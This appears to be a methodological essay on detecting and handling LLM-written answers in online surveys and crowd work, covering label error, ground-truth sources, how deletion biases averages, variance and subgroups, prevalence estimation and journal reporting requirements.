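A perfect filter flags exactly the 40 LLM-written answers. Compared with the reader's labels, it appears to catch only 28 of 66, or 42%, and to make 12 false accusations. Its AUROC also looks much worse than it is. Let *P* be the share of marked answers that are LLM-written (28/66 = 0.42), and *Q* the share of unmarked answers that are (12/934 = 0.01). If the filter's scores don't depend on the reader's mistakes, then:

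measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*P* − *Q*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The perfect filter's measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.71. A filter with a true AUROC of 0.92 would get 0.67, so the labels would hide most of the difference between the two filters.

A reader's labels can also make a bad filter look good. A program that copied the reader's decisions exactly would score perfectly against those labels, even though 58% of the answers it flagged would be human-written.

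Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance*. Two researchers labelled 1,635 short answers from an online lesson for college students who worked as tutors. They labelled 899 as LLM-written and 506 as human, and marked the 230 they disagreed on as "uncertain". Cohen's kappa was 0.64 for the LLM label and 0.68 for the human label.

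Some of the signs in their rubric are questionable. Quotation marks around an answer counted as evidence of an LLM, as in one that began "Carla, let's work together". But tutors had to work out how to respond to a student, and a person could easily put that reply in quotation marks. Improper capitalisation counted as evidence of a human author, even in a long answer that listed benefits such as "Goal Setting" and "Positive Reinforcement".

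The team trained GPT-4o on most of the labels and tested it on 333 other answers. It matched the raters' labels 80% of the time, compared with 70% for GPTZero. A simple classifier using 13 style features based on the rubric reached 77%. Unlike GPTZero, GPT-4o and the simple classifier learned from these two raters' labels, so they could also have learned the raters' mistakes.

The "uncertain" category put GPTZero at a further disadvantage. GPTZero was counted as right on those 51 test answers only if it called the text a mixture of human and AI writing, which is different from text that two raters disagree about. It got none of them right. Without those answers, GPT-4o agrees with the raters about 90% of the time, the simple classifier 88% and GPTZero 82%. GPTZero may also be right in some of the remaining cases where it disagrees with the raters.

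Some evidence from outside the text supports the labels. When the trained model flagged an answer as LLM-written, the tutor had more than double the odds of getting the matching multiple-choice question right. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that some tutors used an LLM for both. But a tutor who understood that particular question might also have written a fuller and more polished answer.

Label errors also weaken the negative result from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who used a single reader and had no measured error rate. But the case against the simple measures doesn't depend on that reader, because *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* reports false positives on answers from 2021, and no reader was needed to identify them.

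### Better sources of ground truth

Answers from before ChatGPT, such as those Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) used, are the cheapest to obtain and are plentiful. They are good for measuring false positives, especially if a researcher can reuse the same question. But they include no LLM-written answers, and people's writing may have changed since. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people now use more of the words that chatbots favour. If so, a filter tested on answers from 2021 will wrongly flag a larger share of people today than it did in the test.

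Researchers can instead assign people to write with or without an LLM. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) did this with 100 people on Prolific, who each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. One group of 55 could use a built-in chatbot however they liked, and the researchers recorded every exchange. The other 45 were not allowed to use an LLM. With these records, researchers can distinguish a fully generated essay from one that a person wrote and the chatbot corrected. Readers often can't tell the two apart from the finished text.

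Assigning people to answer with or without a chatbot has two weaknesses. People in the group without one can secretly use it anyway, unless someone supervises them, as Zhang and colleagues did with their in-person participants. And people who have permission to use an LLM may not behave like those who hide their use. The students in Xu and Malkin's pilot made little effort to disguise the model's text, so a filter tested on their answers would seem better than it is.

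Donated chat logs show what people do when they aren't taking part in a test of LLM use. Sehgal and colleagues used a model to label such logs. It disagreed with a human annotator on 12 of 100 submissions, but it judged only the 1.8% of submissions that overlapped with a ChatGPT message. If it was wrong about 12% of those, always in the same direction, the estimated rate of assistance would be off by only 0.2 percentage points. A reader who mistook 4% of human answers for LLM-written ones would mislabel more than 28,000 answers in a dataset of that size.

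The logs can't provide labels for testing a text filter, because the researchers had neither the answers workers submitted nor logs from other chatbots.

| Source | Reliable human answers? | Reliable LLM-written answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from before ChatGPT | Yes | None |
| Assigned writing at home | Only if people obey | Yes, with full records |
| Supervised writing in person | Yes | Only if some people use an LLM on request |
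| Donated chat logs | Mostly, apart from other chatbots | Only if people also donate their answers |

Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as another source. They would show both the chatbot and the final answer, but they invade people's privacy and may put off the people a researcher wants to observe.

A researcher could also combine three sources to estimate a filter's precision without asking anyone to guess who wrote an answer. Old answers to the same question can supply the false positive rate, records of assigned writing can supply the true positive rate, and donated logs can give a rough contamination rate for the platform.

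## Cleaning a dataset that mixes human and model answers

Once a filter or a reader has flagged some answers, the researcher has to decide what to do with them. The options are to:

- keep every answer and treat it as human
- delete the flagged answers
- delete everything from the people who submitted them
- keep the flagged answers with a label
- run the analysis both with and without them

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed LLM use. Those 44 reported the following reactions, and some reported several:

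| What they did with the answers | Share | What they did about the workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded them | 56.8% | Rejected the submission | 38.6% |
| Kept them with a label | 27.3% | Blocked the worker | 38.6% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 25.0% | Took no action | 29.5% |
| Kept them without special treatment | 13.6% | Withheld payment | 15.9% |

Many of these researchers relied on informal versions of the three simple measures. Among them, 63.6% took unusually fast completion as a sign of LLM use, 31.8% had noticed high similarity between workers' answers, and 29.5% had noticed a close resemblance to known LLM output. Only five had used a detector.

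Velutharambath and colleagues argue that unusually fast answers should be excluded anyway, because they show low effort. But short, honest answers can be just as fast. In the second experiment of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, which had 720 workers, those who admitted using an LLM took 21.9% less time on average. When the researchers made LLM use harder, for example by disabling copying and pasting, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

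Deleting every respondent who has a flagged answer discards much more human data than deleting only the flagged answers. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of human answers and its mistakes are independent, this rule would remove 14% of honest respondents from a survey with three open-ended questions and 40% from one with ten. The researcher would also lose their multiple-choice answers, which a text filter hasn't checked. Deleting respondents makes more sense when there is evidence that they were careless throughout the survey.

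### What deletion does to an average

Write π for the contamination rate. The average of a mixed dataset is then:

observed mean = (1 − π) × human mean + π × model mean

The error is therefore π × (model mean − human mean). If LLM-written answers have the same average as human ones, they don't bias the overall average, however many there are.

In the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that their classifier labelled LLM-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31.2% for the others. The estimated rate of LLM use was 27.6% among workers who faced no restrictions. At that rate, a researcher studying how people summarise would find an average of 33.7%, about 2.5 percentage points too high. (This takes the classifier's labels as correct.)

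The same calculation works for percentages. Suppose 50% of people support banning cars from city centres, and 90% of LLM-written answers do. At 4% contamination, observed support is 51.6%. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the 1.6-point shift matters little. Contamination matters more for rare answers. If 1% of people mention disabled access and 40% of LLM-written answers do, the observed figure is 2.6%, more than twice the true one.

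Now apply the filter from the example with averages one standard deviation apart, which catches 26% of LLM-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Of 1,000 answers, 40 are LLM-written. Deleting the flagged answers removes about 10 of those and 48 human ones:

contamination after deletion = 29.6 / (29.6 + 912) = 3.1%

If the 48 people held the same views as everyone else, observed support for the ban would fall from 51.6% to 51.3%, so the filter would have removed only about a fifth of the error. A researcher who compared the results with and without the filter might wrongly conclude from their similarity that contamination didn't matter, when the filter may simply have missed most of the LLM-written answers.

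But a similarity filter tends to flag people who make the same points as the models, and they may also share the models' opinions. Suppose 80% of the wrongly flagged people support the ban:

| Contamination rate | Support in all answers | Support after deletion | Closer to the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 48.4% | No |
| 1% | 50.4% | 48.7% | No |
| 4% | 51.6% | 49.7% | Yes |
| 10% | 54.0% | 51.7% | Yes |
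| 30% | 62.0% | 58.8% | Yes |

In this example, deletion makes the estimate of support less accurate when contamination is below about 2%. At 4%, the estimate is nearly perfect, but mostly by luck, because the remaining LLM-written answers raise it by about as much as the loss of human respondents lowers it.

A better filter makes deletion much easier to justify. A filter that catches 80% of LLM-written answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would reduce contamination from 4% to 0.8%, while deleting about ten human answers. But a researcher would need to know that the filter performs this well on the survey's own questions.

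### Variety can change when the average doesn't

Some researchers care less about the average answer than about how much people's answers differ. A common measure is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In a mixed dataset it is:

variance = (1 − π) × human variance + π × model variance + π × (1 − π) × (model mean − human mean)²

The last term comes from the distance between the two averages. Because of it, very uniform LLM-written answers can make a dataset look either less or more varied.

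Suppose human answers on a seven-point scale have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. LLMs write 30% of the answers in the dataset, and those answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the LLM answers also average 4, the observed average is correct but the standard deviation falls to 1.28. If they average 6.5, the standard deviation rises to 1.72 because the dataset contains two separate clusters.

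*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that even modest contamination can compress extreme attitudes, which fits the first case. Checking only the average would miss this compression.

Deletion can also change the spread of answers without changing the average. Suppose all answers are human and the filter wrongly flags 5% of them, all from people whose score is exactly 4. Deleting them leaves the average at 4 but raises the standard deviation from 1.50 to 1.54, which makes people look more divided than they are.

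When 4% of answers are LLM-written, only 0.16% of pairs consist of two LLM-written answers, while 7.7% consist of one LLM-written and one human answer. The similarity of LLM-written answers to each other therefore barely affects a measure that averages over all pairs, and their distance from human answers affects it much more. At 30% contamination, 9% of pairs consist of two LLM-written answers, so their similarity to each other begins to affect the average noticeably.

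Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries labelled LLM-written were more uniform than those labelled human, with homogeneity scores of 45.6% and 27.1% respectively. They consider LLM use particularly harmful in studies meant to capture the range of people's preferences or opinions.

### When the filter uses the same measure as the study

A similarity filter is especially risky in a study of how people and models differ. Suppose four people's answers lie at embedding distances of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60 from a model's answer. If the researcher deletes every answer closer than 0.20, the average distance rises from 0.34 to 0.42 and the smallest distance from 0.10 to 0.25.

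This happens even if all four people wrote their own answers. The filter removes the person whose answers are most like the model's, so the remaining answers look less like the model's. If the researcher uses the same model answers for the filter and the study, every remaining distance will be at least the cut-off, and the study will find a minimum difference created by the researcher's filter.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had good reason to delete nothing from their dataset in *Large language models that replace human participants*. Two of their six measures of how models portray groups use the distance from each model answer to the closest human answer, one with SBERT and the other with n-grams. Deleting human answers close to the models' answers would have increased those distances. Any LLM-written answers left in the dataset probably reduced them, making people look more like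 models than they were. The differences they found between people and models are therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

The team tested whether models' answers were closer to those of people with an identity (the in-group) or to those of people imitating it (the out-group). For non-binary people, the reader had marked two in-group answers and six out-group answers as probably LLM-written. The out-group's four extra answers out of 100 hardly affect an average distance, but they could easily be the closest match for many of the model's answers. Keeping them could therefore exaggerate the finding that models write like outsiders.

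Even so, the finding for non-binary people doesn't depend on this effect. On the question about life in American society, answers were significantly closer to the out-group's in 16 of 24 combinations of measure and model. Only 8 of the 24 use the closest answer, so at least 8 of the significant results came from other measures. The difference between two and six marked answers could also be due to chance.

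A researcher who wants to delete answers in such a study would do better with evidence that doesn't depend on the text, such as paste records. The researcher can also run the similarity filter on old human answers to the same question and see how much their difference from the model answers grows. Because these answers were written without LLMs, any growth comes from the filter.

### Who loses their answers

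An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents write in their second language, and all 1,000 wrote their own answers. A filter wrongly flags 15% of the second-language writers and 2.5% of the others. It deletes 30 people from the first group and 20 from the second, for an overall false positive rate of 5%. Second-language writers account for 60% of the deletions, and their share of the sample falls from 20% to 17.9%.

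Weighting can restore the group's share of the sample by counting each remaining member a little more, but it can't recover the opinions of the people who were removed, who may have differed from the rest of the group.

The direction of the bias depends on the filter. SPABD flagged non-native speakers less often than native ones, while NORC's detector made more mistakes on people with postgraduate degrees. A researcher can't know whether a detector treats second-language writers fairly without testing it on them.

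Unequal flag rates alone don't prove that a filter is biased. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that two screening methods flagged people who said they were Hispanic at rates 19 and 22 percentage points higher than non-Hispanic White people. Mercer attributes the gaps to dishonest respondents often claiming to be Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases. Distinguishing a biased filter from a real difference in honesty requires answers from each group that are known to be human.

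The consequences are worse when researchers also punish workers. If the researcher in the earlier example rejected all 58 flagged submissions, 48 honest people and only 10 LLM users would go unpaid. Velutharambath and colleagues also raise concerns about penalising workers on unreliable evidence.

### Estimating contamination without trusting single labels

A filter can be too inaccurate to pick out LLM-written answers and still help to estimate how many there are. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of answers that a filter flags gives the contamination rate (TPR and FPR are the filter's true and false positive rates):

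π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The filter in the earlier example flags 5.84% of the 1,000 answers, so:

π = (5.84% − 5%) / (26% − 5%) = 4%

The estimate is right only because the example assumes that both error rates are known exactly and ignores chance. In a real dataset of 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 11%. If the true false positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply 8.4% contamination, and at 6% the estimate would be slightly below zero.

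The filter with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% does much better. Its 95% interval would be about 2.4% to 5.6%. This correction only works if the error rates are the same in the survey as in the test texts.

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated prevalence in their first experiment in three ways. All three used the same classifier on the same 161 summaries, and the classifier gave each summary a probability of being LLM-written:

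| Method | How it works | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | Count every summary with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9% to 40.1% |
| Probabilistic | Adjust the probabilities to match how often they are right, then average them | 35.2% | 29.8% to 40.6% |
| Corrected | Adjust the count for the classifier's error rates | 35.4% | 27.8% to 43.0% |

The second method uses more information because a summary with a probability of 51% no longer counts as much as one with 99%. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular worker used an LLM.

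The three results are close, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they all depend on the same classifier. The team estimated the classifier's error rates on training data, which may have been easier to classify than new summaries. Copying and pasting is a better check because it wasn't an input to the classifier. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries as LLM-written when the worker had copied or pasted text, and 9% when the worker had not.

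If every worker who didn't copy or paste wrote the summary unaided, that 9% would be the classifier's false positive rate. Assuming the classifier also caught every LLM-written summary, the corrected prevalence would be 27%. This is lower than the published estimates but still high, so moderate classifier error can't account for most of the estimated LLM use in this task.

Höhne and colleagues are exploring whether their BERT classifier could estimate the prevalence of LLM-written answers in web surveys. Their Facebook answers would be a poor source for the false positive rate, because some may be LLM-written. Counting every flag on those answers as a false positive could overstate that rate, and correcting for it would then make the prevalence estimate too low.

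An estimate of π can also limit how wrong a result could be, without deleting anything. For a percentage, the extreme cases are that all LLM-written answers say yes or that none do:

lowest possible human share = (observed share − π) / (1 − π)

highest possible human share = observed share / (1 − π)

If the lowest value comes out below zero or the highest above 100%, the limit is zero or 100%. For an observed support of 51.6%, the limits are:

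| Contamination rate | Lowest possible human support | Highest possible human support |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| 4% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| 30% | 30.9% | 73.7% |

These limits don't include ordinary sampling error. They are wide because they allow for any possible LLM answers, and a researcher can narrow them by collecting model answers to the question. At 1% contamination, even the worst case is harmless for most purposes, but at 30% the survey can't show whether most people support the ban. Calculating these limits is a simple version of the contamination-aware sensitivity analysis that *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends.

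### Pew's test of three cleaning methods

Mercer's study shows how deletion can go wrong in a real dataset. It concerns bogus respondents in general, people who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want the reward. Only 1% of answers to its open-ended question looked AI-generated, though subtler ones may have gone undetected.

In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults who had signed up for online surveys. It then compared three ways of removing bogus respondents:

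- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as having visited the International Space Station.
- Prescreening by the company CloudResearch checked how people answered a few initial questions, along with technical data about their devices.
- Voter file matching kept only people whose name and address led to a record in a national database of registered voters.

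Pew had no ground truth for counting each method's mistakes, so it checked whether signs of careless answering became rarer after deletion. One sign was the primacy effect, the tendency to choose an option more often when it appears near the top of the list.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
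| Gave a problematic open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average primacy effect, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Voter file matching removed nearly two-thirds of the sample and made the data worse. It deleted everyone who had declined to give their name and address, about half of the respondents. Yet these people were less likely to be bogus. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter. The method mistook a wish for privacy for dishonesty, much as a text filter can mistake an ordinary opinion for LLM output.

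The other two methods improved the data, but the fall in yes answers makes trap questions look somewhat better than they are. Respondents failed a trap question by answering yes to something untrue, so removing them would leave fewer who say yes to everything. The smaller primacy effect is better evidence, because answering yes to a trap question doesn't directly depend on the order of options in other questions.

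Before any deletion, the sample had Harris and Trump tied, which was close to Trump's actual lead of about 2 points. Deleting responses with any of the three methods moved the estimate further from the actual result. Harris supporters seem to have been overrepresented among the honest respondents, while bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. These two errors largely cancelled out until deletion removed one of them.

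Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents name whoever won the election. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people who said yes to everything favoured Joe Biden by wide margins.

A filter can therefore improve the data and still make a particular estimate less accurate. A researcher who chose a filter by how well it reproduced the election result would have kept everyone, including people who claimed to have been in space. It is safer to judge a filter by several signs of data quality that the filter does not use.

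### Fourteen participants out of 1,542

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took a much more cautious approach in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They gave 2,159 people on Prolific moral dilemmas from Reddit and showed most of them how other readers had judged each case. Participants could then explain why they had or hadn't changed their minds, and 1,542 of them wrote 2,769 explanations.

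An early manual check found about 18 suspicious explanations among 727. More than 2,000 remained, so the team used GPTZero, a commercial detector. They combined each participant's explanations into one text, which gave the detector more words to assess and meant it could falsely flag each person only once. GPTZero estimated a probability of AI writing above 50% for 21 participants.

The researchers then read those 21 texts. They kept seven that were under 250 characters and didn't read like AI-generated text, and removed the other 14 participants' explanations. They based the length check on explanations they had generated with an LLM, which averaged 53 words, while the participants' own averaged 25.

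Checking length is a sensible way to protect honest people, since most participants wrote short explanations, but it also misses some LLM users. The shortest LLM-generated explanation had 118 characters, and a quarter of them had 268 or fewer. A participant could also ask an LLM for a single sentence.

It isn't clear that any of the 14 had used an LLM. The combined texts averaged about 45 words. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas's results put GPTZero's false positive rate at about 2.4%. Chen and colleagues found a flag rate of 1.4%, so the correction formula gives an estimate below zero. If GPTZero made no false positives at all and caught 91% of LLM users, the estimate would be 1.5%. The flags are therefore consistent with anything from no LLM use to a little over 1%. (The two studies didn't use the same cut-off, so the comparison is rough.)

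The decision hardly affects the results. The researchers removed 25 of 2,769 explanations, or 0.9%, which can't change any percentage across all explanations by more than about 0.9 points. The main results don't depend on the explanations and include all 2,159 participants. By deleting only the suspicious text, the researchers avoided discarding judgements that the detector hadn't tested.

Deleting the explanations had a small side effect on a later analysis of who chose to write one. The team counted the deleted explanations as missing, so the 14 participants appear to have written nothing. A separate label for deleted text would have avoided this.

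### What journals want researchers to report

Chen and colleagues described each step and gave the counts, so readers can judge the cleaning for themselves. Some journals now require at least part of this. Under guidelines updated in June 2026, Psychological Science requires a statement in the method section of every study that collects data online without direct supervision. Authors must do one of two things:

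- Describe how they prevented or detected automated and AI-generated answers, which kinds of automation their procedures can catch, and what the known limitations are.
- State that they used no such procedures and explain why this is unlikely to have compromised the data.

The journal doesn't prescribe a method, but it does ask authors to discuss trade-offs, such as losing paste records when they block pasting. For open-ended answers, it suggests checking for similar responses and for repeated words or phrases. These checks are closely related to embedding distance and n-gram overlap. A researcher could comply by using one of these weak filters and admitting that the cut-off was a rule of thumb.

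Other requirements in the same guidelines may be more useful. Authors must report how many observations they excluded and why, and they must share their data, including the excluded observations, unless they have a good reason not to. Other researchers can then put the excluded answers back, try a different cut-off or apply a better detector.

The guidelines don't explicitly require researchers to report a filter's true and false positive rates. Without those rates, readers who know how many answers were deleted still can't estimate how many of them were written by people. A researcher who has tested the filter on answers of known origin can add both rates in one sentence, along with the length and source of the test answers. Anyone who hasn't tested it can still report the results with and without the flagged answers.
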